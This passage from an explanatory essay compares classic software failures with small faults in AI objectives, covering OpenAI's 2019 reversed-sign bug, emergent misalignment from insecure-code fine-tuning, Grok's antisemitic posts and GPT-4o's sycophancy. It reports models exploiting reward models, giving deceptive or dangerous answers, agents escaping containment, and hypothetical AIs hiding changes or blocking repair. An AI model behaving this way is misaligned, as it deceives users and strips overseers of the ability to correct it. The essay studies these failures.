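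The supplier was following its instructions when it made the computer shut down, although the unprotected conversion looks like an implementation error. The engineers had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the guidance unit's requirements, so nobody tested the unit against it. They simulated the full flight with software stand-ins in place of the guidance units. The Board concluded that a ground test with simulated signals for the planned trajectory would have exposed the fault.

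### Knight Capital, 2012

Knight Capital was a US stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million because it had installed new software incorrectly. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described what happened in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller orders and sent them to the exchanges. The router still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter was supposed to stop Power Peg once it had bought or sold enough shares. In 2005 programmers moved the counter to another part of the router, which left Power Peg with no way to detect when to stop, and they did not retest it.

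In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme. The new code replaced Power Peg and reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting) that had once switched it on. A technician forgot to copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers. Knight had no rule requiring a second person to check the work, so nobody noticed.

When trading began, seven servers worked correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg, which kept sending orders for shares it had already bought or sold. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, and Knight lost an average of roughly $10 million per minute. The trades also affected other investors, since the price of 37 of the stocks moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading.

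Knight could have caught the mistake before the market opened. From about 8:01 that morning, its systems sent staff 97 automatic e-mails containing the words "Power Peg disabled", but the company had not set them up as alerts and staff generally did not read such messages. Senior staff saw an unusual position building up when the market opened. The account that held it had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop the orders.

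Staff first tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which made things worse by activating Power Peg on those servers too. The damage ended when Knight stopped sending the orders. The SEC (2013) later announced a $12 million settlement in its first case under the rule requiring brokers to control such risks. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

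### CrowdStrike, 2024

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a security program that companies install to detect attacks on their computers. Its engineers regularly send Falcon descriptions of new suspicious behaviour, and each description fills in a fixed set of fields. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that a set introduced in February 2024 had 21 fields, but Falcon's code supplied only 20 values to compare with them.

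At first, this caused no trouble. Every description had a wildcard in the 21st field, meaning any value would do, so Falcon never tried to read the missing value. On 19 July, CrowdStrike sent a description that required a particular value there. Falcon tried to read the 21st item in a list of 20, read memory beyond the end of the list, and crashed. Because part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the Windows operating system, the whole computer crashed with it.

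A bounds check, a safeguard that stops a program from reading past the end of a list, would have prevented the crash. CrowdStrike's checking program missed the problem because it was built on the assumption that Falcon would supply 21 values, and the company's tests missed it because they used wildcards in the last field. The company released new versions of Falcon in stages, starting with its own staff, but it didn't do this with the descriptions. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released the faulty file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later.

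By then the update had reached about 8.5 million machines. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) put this at less than 1% of all Windows computers, but many belonged to organisations that ran critical services. Airlines grounded flights, hospitals cancelled surgery, and some emergency call systems had problems. Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, scanned US hospitals' internet services from outside and found disruptions at 759 of 2,232 hospitals. Of the 1,098 services affected, 239 dealt directly with patient care, such as medical imaging and fetal monitoring. Their method could not show whether any patients came to harm.

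*CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024), published by the insurer Parametrix five days after the outage, estimates the direct loss to the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion. The estimate leaves out smaller companies and most of the world. The Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption* breaks the loss down by industry, with healthcare losing the most, at $1.94 billion.

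Withdrawing the file prevented new crashes but did not restart the computers that had already crashed. Tully and colleagues report that technicians needed direct access to each machine, because they could not install the repair over the internet. *Testimony of Adam Meyers* (2024), given to Congress on CrowdStrike's behalf, states that the company introduced automated repair techniques on 22 July and that about 99% of its Windows installations were back online by 29 July.

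An error can spread around the world in just over an hour without any intelligence directing it. CrowdStrike's Falcon software includes machine-learning models, but the company describes the faulty content as separate from them. The error spread because many organisations had allowed one company to change the core of their computers automatically.

### What limited the harm

| Case | How long the fault went unnoticed | From first failure until the faulty action stopped | What stopped it |
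|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane 5 | Years, in software reused from Ariane 4 | About 2 seconds | The rocket's self-destruct system |
| Knight Capital | 7 years, from moving the counter | About 45 minutes | Knight stopped sending orders |
| CrowdStrike | Almost 5 months | 78 minutes, then up to 10 days of repairs for most machines | The company withdrew the file, and technicians repaired the machines |

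All three faults were in software that had seemed to work, and each did harm only when conditions changed. People trusted the software partly because of that record. CrowdStrike, for example, listed earlier successful releases among its reasons for sending out the July file.

Each program also did one narrow job. Ariane's guidance unit could send a rocket off course, and Knight's router could buy and sell shares, but neither could do anything else. A crashed computer disrupts a hospital, but it does nothing to stop a technician from repairing it.

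None of the programs worked around the repair, either. Knight's first fix failed because staff misunderstood the fault, and Power Peg did the same thing on the other seven servers as it had on the eighth. A program that rerouted its orders whenever someone closed a route would have been a different kind of problem. At the hearing recorded in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *An Outage Strikes* (2025), the subcommittee chairman, Andrew Garbarino, asked people to imagine what a skilled and determined state could do if a routine update could cause so much disruption. In the argument about AI, the same question applies to a program that can itself choose what to do next.

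Finally, the damage was limited because people still had working equipment and knew what to fix. The CrowdStrike update left more than 99% of Windows machines unaffected. Ariane 5's backup offered no such protection because it ran the same software and so had the same fault. Similarly, if a company uses one copy of an AI model to check another, both may make the same mistake.

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* recommends checks and balances so that one wrong estimate of the situation does not spread through a whole system. Their most serious example is a missile-defence system that mistakenly detects an attack and launches a counterattack. They note that a person could make the same mistake, so the danger comes from the missing check as much as from the computer. Ariane 5 had no check to stop the diagnostic data from steering the rocket.

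### The space-probe argument

People who expect powerful AI to be more dangerous than ordinary software often compare it to a space probe. Engineers can test a probe on the ground for years but can't reproduce the whole journey there. After launch, nobody can open it up, so one overlooked bug may end the mission. Careful teams have lost probes this way even though they knew how hard repairs would be.

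Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute with him, make a version of this argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They compare a probe's launch to the point when an AI becomes able to overpower the people in charge of it. Until then, developers can study its faults and try again, but afterward their methods have to work the first time, on a system more capable than any they have tested. They think AI is a harder case than a probe, partly because engineers understand a probe's parts better than developers understand a trained model, and partly because an AI might try to stop people from repairing it.

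That last difference matters most to the argument, because distance alone does not rule out repair. In 2024 NASA engineers restored data from Voyager 1, a probe beyond the edge of the solar system, by sending it new instructions that worked around a failed memory chip. That same year, technicians could not use the internet to fix office computers crashed by the CrowdStrike update, even when they were standing next to them. Repair depends on whether the faulty system still accepts corrections, and so far most AI systems have. When a reversed sign in OpenAI's code caused a language model to learn the wrong behaviour, the researchers could correct the code and train again.

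Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that such systems were too weak to prevent repairs. A more capable system with a flawed objective would have the same reason to block them as Bostrom's paperclip maker. This is plausible for an agent that plans far enough ahead, but the three software failures provide no evidence about it because none of the programs could recognize an attempt to repair it.

### AI as a normal technology

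Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) argues against treating powerful AI as a one-off launch. They expect AI to change the world about as much as electricity did, and about as gradually. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because owners had to redesign the buildings and the way people worked in them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be especially slow where mistakes are dangerous, because organisations there demand evidence that a system works, and regulators often require it.

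Some argue that a dangerous flaw would usually show up while a system had little power. They find it implausible that a company would put an AI in charge of something important if it interpreted instructions as literally as the paperclip maker does, because such an AI would already have failed at smaller jobs. They also cite self-driving cars, where companies with poor safety records have dropped out while more careful ones have expanded.

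Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that safety doesn't require a model to have exactly the right goals. Engineers can limit what a system can access, monitor it, and install automatic cut-offs. These methods already protect people from unreliable machines and employees, and AI can help operate them. Since some failures will still get through, they want governments to invest in resilience, meaning the ability to absorb damage and recover. They warn against concentrating AI in a few companies in the name of safety, because this creates single points of failure.

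CrowdStrike is a good example of such a point, and the recovery also supports their case. The company now releases descriptions in stages, checks the number of fields and lets customers decide when to install updates. These fixes didn't require a new science of safety. The same is true of Knight, where the SEC concluded that simply double-checking the installation could have prevented the loss.

But the cases also show a weakness in relying on gradual adoption. CrowdStrike took years to win its customers, and then one file reached millions of their machines in 78 minutes. Slow adoption delays the first use of a technology without slowing later changes to systems that people already depend on. An AI company that runs a model on its own servers can update it for all its customers at once, unless it chooses to do so in stages.

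Organisations also do not reliably learn from smaller failures. Eric Swalwell, the senior Democrat at the hearing, recalled that the security company Symantec had crashed its customers' computers with a faulty update in 2007. Symantec responded by releasing updates in stages, moving code out of the kernel and adding a way to restore computers automatically to a working state. Seventeen years later, CrowdStrike was still sending its descriptions to everyone at once. Knight had a warning in October 2011, when it accidentally traded on test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed the system involved but did not ask whether its other systems might also send wrong orders.

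### What each side must show about repair

To support their conclusion, Yudkowsky and Soares need good reason to think that an AI would become able to prevent repair before people noticed it trying, and that work on weaker systems would not have taught people how to stop it. Showing that powerful AI will have bugs nobody notices before release is not enough, since Ariane 5 had such a bug and its successors flew. If an AI's early attempts to prevent repair were clumsy and visible, developers would get the practice that, according to the space-probe argument, they won't have.

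Narayanan and Kapoor need to show that people will keep the means to repair faulty systems as AI becomes more capable and more useful. Limited access protects people only if the limits hold, and in 2026 some agents got out of environments that were supposed to contain them. People also need to be able to make repairs without the faulty system's help, which becomes harder if companies use AI to monitor AI and to write the fixes.

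Someone also has to be willing to switch the system off, which causes more disruption as more work depends on it. Knight's router did nothing to prevent a shutdown, yet it stayed connected to the market for 45 minutes while staff looked for the fault. The SEC found that staff had no clear guidance on when to disconnect it.

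## A reversed sign, insecure code and other small faults in language models

In 2019 OpenAI tried to train a language model to write cheerful prose, but a bug in its code made the model write only sexually explicit text. The model still wrote fluent English, whereas Ariane 5's guidance computers shut down when their fault occurred. The case is relevant to the argument about powerful AI because the bug changed the system's goal while leaving its abilities intact.

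### OpenAI's reversed sign

The bug appeared in an early attempt to train a language model on human judgements. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, started with GPT-2, which OpenAI had already trained to predict text. They wanted it to continue short excerpts from books in a "positive and happy" way.

Nobody can write a formula for happy prose, so the group relied on people's judgments. Labelers read an excerpt with four possible continuations and picked the best. About 5,000 of these choices were enough to train a reward model, a second network that predicts how much people will like a continuation. GPT-2 then wrote continuations, the reward model scored them, and the training program made high-scoring text more likely. A normal run repeated this for two million continuations. Labelers preferred the result to the original model's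 text 88% of the time.

A model that learns only to please a reward model will exploit the reward model's mistakes. The group showed this with an automatic scorer that had learned from Amazon reviews. GPT-2 responded to one excerpt after another with strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily", and the scorer put the chance that this was positive at 99.97%. To prevent this, the group subtracted a penalty for drifting away from natural text. GPT-2 therefore learned to increase

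*R*(*x*, *y*) = *r*(*x*, *y*) − *β* log[*π*(*y*|*x*) / *ρ*(*y*|*x*)].

The symbols mean the following:

- *x* is the excerpt and *y* is the continuation.
- *r*(*x*, *y*) is the reward model's score, which is high if people would probably like the continuation.
- *ρ*(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the model gave to *y* before this training began.
- *π*(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the model gives to *y* now.
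- *β* is a positive number that sets the weight of the penalty.
- *R*(*x*, *y*) is the total reward.

If training has made a continuation eight times as likely as it was at the start, the penalty is *β* × log 8, or about 2.1*β*. The average of this logarithm over everything the model writes is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Labelers judged only the mood of the text, and the group relied on the KL penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

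### Which reversals give gibberish

While reorganising their code, the researchers introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. They explain that reversing the reward alone would usually produce incoherent text, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty. Training therefore pushed the model towards negative sentiment while keeping its output close to natural language.

This explanation is confusing at first, because reversing *r* alone would leave the penalty in place and the text fluent. It makes sense if "the reward" means the whole quantity *R*. Writing *K* for the logarithm, the possible reversals are:

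| What the bug reverses | What the model learns to increase | Expected text |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | *r* − *βK* | Natural and happy |
| The whole reward | −*r* + *βK* | Incoherent |
| The penalty alone | *r* + *βK* | Incoherent |
| The whole reward, and the penalty a second time | −*r* − *βK* | Natural, and of the kind people rated worst |

With a plus sign in front of *βK*, the model is rewarded for writing text that was very unlikely under the original GPT-2. GPT-2 builds text from a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each continuation was 24 tokens long. Almost all sequences of 24 tokens are nonsense, so the easiest way to earn that reward is to write nonsense.

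OpenAI's bug reversed the penalty twice, which left it unchanged, so the net effect was a single minus sign in front of *r*. Writer's *The true story of how GPT-2 became maximally lewd*, the script of a popular video, describes the bug this way. It attributes the bug to a typo, whereas Ziegler and colleagues attribute it to a reorganisation of the code.

The group also gives a formula for the best possible model when the penalty works properly. Such a model produces each continuation with a probability proportional to

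*ρ*(*y*|*x*) × exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/*β*).

If *β* is 1 and the original model assigns equal probability to two continuations, a smile with a score of +2 and a slammed door with a score of −2, the trained model will produce the smile about 55 times as often, since exp(4) is about 55. Reversing the sign of *r* makes the slammed door 55 times as common instead. The reversal doesn't change *ρ*, the part of the formula that contains the model's command of English, so a string of nonsense that started out a trillion times less likely than either continuation will stay very rare in both cases, unless its score is enormous.

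The text turned sexually explicit because the labelers had been told to treat explicit or otherwise offensive content as strongly negative, even if it expressed a positive attitude. This rule was meant to keep such content out, but once the sign was reversed, that content received the highest reward. The model soon produced nothing else, however innocent the excerpt. Ziegler and colleagues called the result "maximally bad output", which is true only by the standard of the labelers' instructions, since a model could write worse things.

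### Why nobody stopped the run

The researchers were asleep while the model trained and noticed the problem only after training had finished. An automatic check on whether the reward was rising might not have helped, since the program was increasing the reversed reward.

Ziegler and colleagues suggested a safeguard based on Toyota's Andon cord, a rope that any factory worker who sees a defect can pull to stop the production line. A similar mechanism would have let any labeler halt the training. In some of the group's runs, labelers judged new text while the model was still learning, and OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) reports that judgements typically took about 30 minutes to come back. With such a mechanism, a labeler could therefore have stopped a bad run of this kind within an hour.

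An Andon cord works only if the person holding it can recognise the defect. Most people would notice that a children's scene had turned pornographic but would miss a security hole in a page of working code.

The only harm was a wasted training run and whatever the labelers had to read. This was an implementation error, because the code departed from a sound design. The same project also produced a specification error, in which the code worked as written but taught the model to satisfy hurried labelers. When the group trained GPT-2 to summarise news articles and Reddit posts, it learned to copy whole sentences from them. Labelers preferred its summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 96% of the time, although the researchers thought the human ones were better. Checking for copied sentences is quick, and some labelers apparently did that instead of checking accuracy.

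### Do most bugs only break things?

One could object that the 2019 case is a rare exception, because most programming mistakes make a system worse at everything, and a system that doesn't work is not very dangerous. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) supports this view by listing more than 20 details that programmers need to get right when they train a model on human preferences. For example, if engineers leave on dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, the calculation of the KL penalty becomes unreliable and training goes wrong. If the code confuses the marker that ends a text with the blank filler that makes all texts the same length, the model never learns to stop and its summaries often run on.

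Engineers notice faults like these because the resulting system works badly. In *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, an online discussion of OpenAI's error, one participant reported accidentally training systems on a reversed objective many times and said the systems had simply failed to learn. Another thought that a reversed reward would make an AI programmer write garbage code.

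Harmless bugs can be much more common than harmful ones, but that doesn't make the harmful ones any safer. Developers usually catch a bug that ruins a model's abilities before release. They are more likely to miss one that leaves those abilities intact but changes what the model uses them for, because the model still seems to work. There is no count of how many bugs are of each kind, but the second kind can happen in any program where one part keeps the output competent and another ranks the competent outputs.

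Drug-design software has the same structure. One company's program looked for molecules that were active in the body and not toxic. To find out how easily someone could misuse it, the company reversed the toxicity target and left the activity target unchanged. Within six hours the program had found one of the most potent chemical weapons known, along with many candidates that it predicted to be deadlier. The company reversed the sign on purpose and got a list of molecules on a computer, but the program didn't need any new ability to produce it.

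A faulty model can seem competent and still be caught before release. OpenAI's reversed model wrote good English, but anyone who read a page of its output would have refused to release it. The most worrying faults are those that leave a system capable and that testing doesn't detect.

### One sign away from the opposite of human values

Some people drew a more alarming conclusion from the 2019 bug. If developers gave a powerful AI a precise representation of what people value, the same representation would also specify what people would hate most, and a single wrong sign could make the system pursue that instead. They call this outcome "hyperexistential", meaning worse than extinction. If the worry is right, progress on describing human values to machines makes this kind of accident worse.

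The mathematics of OpenAI's objective supports part of this. With *r* reversed, the formula for the best model becomes *ρ* × exp(−*r*/*β*), which favors low scores as precisely as the original favored high ones. Because the reward model had learned what labelers rejected most strongly, the reversed sign trained GPT-2 to produce that kind of text. A vague reward model would have made its output only vaguely gloomy.

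One argument against the worry is that a reversed sign would make an AI seek the worst fate for humanity only if the AI had an almost perfect account of human values, a strong ability to act on it, and no other errors. One participant thought an AI with a crude account and a reversed sign would just use people as fuel and building material. The argument therefore addresses the fear of something worse than extinction, but not the fear of extinction.

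Another argument is that a system that learns from the start to pursue the reversed goal would behave badly while it was still weak, so its developers would notice and switch it off. The participant who made this argument put the chance that such a system would kill everyone first at less than one in a million, and didn't go lower mainly because they distrusted smaller numbers. Another lowered their estimate from about 1 in 3,000 to about 1 in 30,000 after hearing the argument. Neither had any data to base a number on. One participant suggested spending an extra hour reading the code, which could have caught OpenAI's bug. The participant who gave the one-in-a-million figure objected that somebody would have to persuade other developers to do this, and that trying would mainly make them think worries about AI risk are crazy.

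The worried participants doubted that developers would notice the error in time, because the people in charge might be negligent or in a race, and a clever system might hide it. Their critics answered that deception takes skill, which a system with a reversed goal would not have had time to learn. That answer is less convincing now because it depends on an AI learning its skills and its goal together, whereas developers now give a model most of its knowledge in pre-training and add the reward afterwards, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. A model could therefore know a good deal about deception before a faulty reward starts to affect it.

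The faulty reward would still have to change the model's behaviour gradually, and people could see the early changes if they looked. In the worst version of this accident, the model would have to hide the changes before anyone noticed them. The 2019 bug is not evidence that this can happen, because GPT-2 did not hide its behaviour.

### What has changed in training since 2019

GPT-2 is long obsolete, and developers have reorganised this kind of training several times. Huang and colleagues describe the usual later version, in which engineers first train the model on good answers that people have written. They then train a reward model on pairs of answers in which a person has marked the better one. In the last stage, the model learns to raise its score from the reward model, while a KL penalty keeps it close to the version from the first stage. Ziegler and colleagues had recommended gathering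 human judgements in batches instead of during training, partly because that made errors easier to find.

Some developers have dropped the last stage and use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model on the marked pairs without a separate reward model. For each pair, DPO compares how much more likely each answer has become since training began, and increases the gap in favour of the better one. DPO has no reward whose sign a programmer could reverse, but swapping the columns for the better and worse answers is an equivalent mistake. The same formula then trains the model to prefer the worse answers, while still discouraging it from straying far from natural text.

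When developers train a model on problems with checkable answers, a mistake in the checking program acts like a mistake in the reward model.

The KL penalty, which let GPT-2 stay fluent while its goal was reversed, is still in use. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) calls it common in practice and gives fluency as one reason. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, presents essentially the same objective as Ziegler and colleagues.

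Developers now test models much more before releasing them. This would almost certainly catch a fault as crude as the one in 2019, but it does not catch everything. In April 2025 an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, made it sycophantic: it flattered and agreed with users too readily. According to a summary of OpenAI's explanation by Nathan Lambert, who teaches a course on training with human feedback, the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which outweighed the main rewards in training. The model did well on standard tests, and users in trials preferred it. Expert testers said that it "felt off", but the company had no test for sycophancy that could confirm this. The code apparently did what its developers intended, so this was a specification error, and it reached the public because users liked the result.

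### Models trained to write insecure code

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that a narrow fault in training data can have much wider effects than the data would suggest. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer containing a security hole that the user had not asked for and the assistant did not mention. No example praised violence or discussed politics.

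The resulting model wrote insecure code, but when people asked about things unrelated to programming, it also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes these results and uses the original name for the effect, "emergent misalignment".

The original experiment had two controls. One set of models learned from secure code, and another learned from insecure code that the user had requested for an educational purpose, such as a class on security. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), neither set became broadly misaligned. The educational result is more surprising because those models also learned to write insecure code, though for a different apparent reason.

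*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and found that training on insecure code raised the rate of misaligned answers by 13.4 percentage points on a general test and by 23.1 points on a test of deception. The paper is also the best reason not to generalise too far, because only two of the 12 open models it tested became misaligned in both training runs. The 12 models ranged from 4 billion to 671 billion parameters, and the two that became misaligned both times had 235 billion and 671 billion.

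OpenAI researchers found the effect outside code too. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. After training on bad car advice, the model suggested robbing a bank or starting a Ponzi scheme to someone who needed money quickly. Subtly wrong advice, which people checking a dataset are more likely to miss, produced slightly more misalignment than obviously absurd advice.

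Wang and colleagues also ran an experiment that closely resembles the 2019 bug. They trained o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, with a grader that rewarded wrong answers in one subject. The model received only a score, with no examples of bad behaviour to copy. It still became misaligned in other subjects, and its reasoning sometimes mentioned playing a character such as a "bad boy". Longer training also made the models less coherent, so the group evaluated versions from before incoherence became common. A reversed grader can therefore make a model both less competent and misaligned, to varying degrees.

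All of these faults were deliberate, and they harmed nobody outside the laboratory. The fault in Betley's study was in the training data. The dataset was small compared with the text that GPT-4o had already learned from, but all 6,000 examples were bad, which made the fault much larger than one misplaced minus sign. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples, mild misalignment appeared when 75% of the code examples or 25% of the health advice examples were bad. An accidental error in data collection would rarely be that large, but someone could deliberately poison a dataset to that extent.

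### Why a narrow fault spreads

The leading explanation is that models learn to imitate many kinds of characters during pre-training, including unpleasant ones. Somebody who hands over insecure code without a warning is probably careless or malicious. Training a model to give such answers can teach it only that habit, or make it act more like such a person in general. If the general change is easier to learn, the model will also act like that person when asked about medicine or politics. The educational control fits this explanation, because a teacher who shows students a security hole has no bad intentions.

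Wang and colleagues looked for such characters inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into separate patterns, in this case 2.1 million. They picked out 1,000 patterns that had become more active after the harmful fine-tuning and added each one to the original model. The pattern with the strongest effect was usually most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, and the group called it the "toxic persona". Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from a misaligned model suppressed the bad behaviour.

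In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) did similar work on four open models. Strengthening a single pattern made models that had been behaving well give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They also searched a million web documents for the origin of these patterns and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

This gives the sign-reversal worry some support, because a model can contain something like a direction along which its behaviour gets better or worse, and researchers can push it either way. But what the model has learned about wrongdoing is as conventional as what it has learned about virtue, so pushing it far toward worse behaviour produces an easily recognised stock villain from the internet rather than the exact opposite of what people value.

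*Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises research that helps explain why a model trained on one bad habit changes more generally. Different kinds of harmful fine-tuning lead to much the same internal pattern, and this broad change fits the training data better and is more stable than learning only the one habit.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* offers another explanation, that narrow fine-tuning wears away a model's earlier safety training. Wang and colleagues have evidence that this isn't the full explanation. When they repeated their fine-tuning on a version of GPT-4o without safety training, it became about as misaligned as the normal version. In the experiments with a grader, however, models without safety training became much more misaligned, so earlier training does seem to offer some protection there. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) suggests that fine-tuning may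 damage a model's ability to keep its characters distinct. It proposes training a model on harmful examples while forcing it to preserve that ability, to see whether the assistant still becomes misaligned.

### How well retraining repairs it

After GPT-4o had been trained on insecure code, Wang and colleagues trained it on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each. Misalignment on their main test fell to 0.1%, a single ambiguous answer. Training on the same amount of correct health advice instead reduced it to 0.5%, even though the original fault had nothing to do with health. Some kinds of bad behaviour did not fully return to normal on a broader test, but the group thought this type of misalignment was easy to mitigate.

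Dubiński and colleagues showed that such a repair can hide the fault. They trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. The models passed the standard tests, but they gave some misaligned answers when the researchers told them to answer in a template that looked like Python code, even when the questions were unrelated to programming.

Mixing good data with bad had a similar result. Trained on 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary conversation, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the standard questions and 25% of the time with the code template. When only 20% of the data was insecure code, the rate with the template was still 22.3%. In another experiment, a fifth of the training data was fish recipes that contained poison, and the rest was safe recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers when asked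 what to do about boredom on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when it was asked about boredom on a fishing trip.

The educational control also proved less reassuring. GPT-4.1, a later model, behaved well after training on insecure code meant for teaching, but became misaligned when a question mentioned an educational purpose. Developers have tried a related method called inoculation prompting, which adds to the training examples a statement that the bad behaviour is allowed. This stops the behaviour from spreading to ordinary questions, but a similar statement can trigger it later, even one with the opposite meaning. The problem was smaller but did not disappear when the model learned from its own answers or from examples with written-out reasoning, as models often do in production training.

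Other researchers have tried to block the harmful pattern during training. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that two published methods fail because the model learns to represent the same trait in another way. The paper's own method removes the pattern outright, and the misalignment had not returned after a second pass through the training data.

A repair to a misaligned model is harder to confirm than a repair to a computer in the CrowdStrike outage, which technicians knew was fixed when it started. A developer who retrains the model can see only that it passes the tests. The fault may survive in situations that resemble the original bad data, even if the model does not resist correction. Monitoring the model's internal patterns may help, since Wang and colleagues saw the toxic persona become more active with as little as 5% bad data, well before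 they could detect a problem from the model's answers.

### Grok's old instructions, July 2025

Grok is a chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. In July 2025 it posted antisemitic comments there, invoked Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

xAI blamed a code change. According to its statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July altered code "upstream" of the chatbot, meaning code that runs before the language model does. The change unexpectedly added a set of outdated instructions to those Grok received, which affected how it interpreted users' posts. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot. The company then removed the old code, reorganised the system and published Grok's new instructions. Wccftech's *Grok meltdown* quotes its claim that the fault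 was "independent of the underlying language model".

On this account, it was an implementation error much like the one that revived Knight Capital's abandoned Power Peg function. The harm and the repair were both quick because instructions take effect as soon as a model processes them.

A stray piece of code may not fully explain Grok's behavior. Madison Czopek's *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (2025) reports that xAI had changed Grok's public instructions over the preceding holiday weekend, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". If that instruction contributed, part of the fault was a specification error, because somebody wrote it on purpose and the system followed it further than they wanted. Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which puts some of the blame on users who provoked it. xAI has an interest in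 blaming stray code, and its investigation was internal.

The harm was offensive posts that anyone on X could read. Unlike the models in the laboratory experiments, Grok was already in public use when the fault took effect. Publishing a chatbot's instructions lets outsiders look for mistakes in them, but it would not have revealed the July fault because, by xAI's account, the code was adding instructions the company thought it had retired.

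## When a small error in an AI system's objective stays small

An error in an AI system's objective can do only limited harm if the system scores every available action almost as its makers would. Mathematically, the action with the highest score must then be nearly as good, by the makers' standards, as the best one available. Most of the theoretical case for catastrophe is about how a system that picks the highest score could score some actions very differently from its makers.

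Let *u*(*x*) be the value that the makers place on an action *x*, and let *v*(*x*) be the score that the program gives it. Suppose the two differ by at most ε for every action the system could take. Call the truly best action *a* and the system's choice *b*. The proof has three steps:

- *u*(*b*) ≥ *v*(*b*) − ε, because the program overrates *b* by at most ε.
- *v*(*b*) ≥ *v*(*a*), because the system chose *b*.
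- *v*(*a*) ≥ *u*(*a*) − ε, because the program underrates *a* by at most ε.

Together these give *u*(*b*) ≥ *u*(*a*) − 2ε, so the system loses at most 2ε. The loss can reach 2ε if the program underrates the best action by ε and overrates another by ε.

Suppose an AI system plans deliveries for a haulage firm. Schedules A and B are sensible, but schedule C saves time by skipping every brake inspection.

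| | Intended value | Slightly wrong scores | C badly overrated | Every sign reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9.2 | 9.2 | −10 |
| B | 8.5 | 9.4 | 9.4 | −8.5 |
| C | −100 | −99.5 | 12 | 100 |
| System's choice | A | B | C | C |
| Loss | 0 | 1.5 | 110 | 110 |

None of the slightly wrong scores is off by more than 1. The system picks B instead of A and loses 1.5, which is within the bound of 2. If the program wrongly gives C a score of 12, the system picks C, skips the inspections, and loses 110, even though its scores for A and B are as accurate as before.

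The last column shows the effect of a reversed sign, like the one in OpenAI's code in 2019. A system that could only do A or B would pick B and lose 1.5, no more than it lost through the tiny errors. If it could also do C, the same bug would make it lose 110, over 70 times as much. The bug may be a single character, but it changes the scores by 20, 17 and 200, so it isn't small in the sense the proof requires.

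### Why testing doesn't establish the condition

The bound depends on the largest error among all the available actions, and testing a sample of actions can easily miss that error. Suppose a system has a million possible actions and its program scores all but one of them correctly. Engineers who check 1,000 at random have a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the wrong score. If that score is the highest, a system that compares all million actions will choose that action every time.

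Searching for outputs with high scores also favors outputs whose scores are too high, so the search finds scoring errors more often than it would by chance. GPT-2, for example, wrote strings of nonsense that a program trained on Amazon reviews rated as almost certainly positive.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Olah and colleagues, describes several ways this can happen in ordinary machine learning. Three of the group had advised Karnofsky on his forecast that year. The paper notes that bugs become more likely as a program gets more complicated, and argues that exploitable flaws in a reward similarly become more likely as an agent has more strategies to choose from. One such flaw could be a buffer overflow, a coding mistake that lets data spill into memory meant for something else. An agent that found one might use it to write itself a high score, which would earn reward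 as well as any other strategy.

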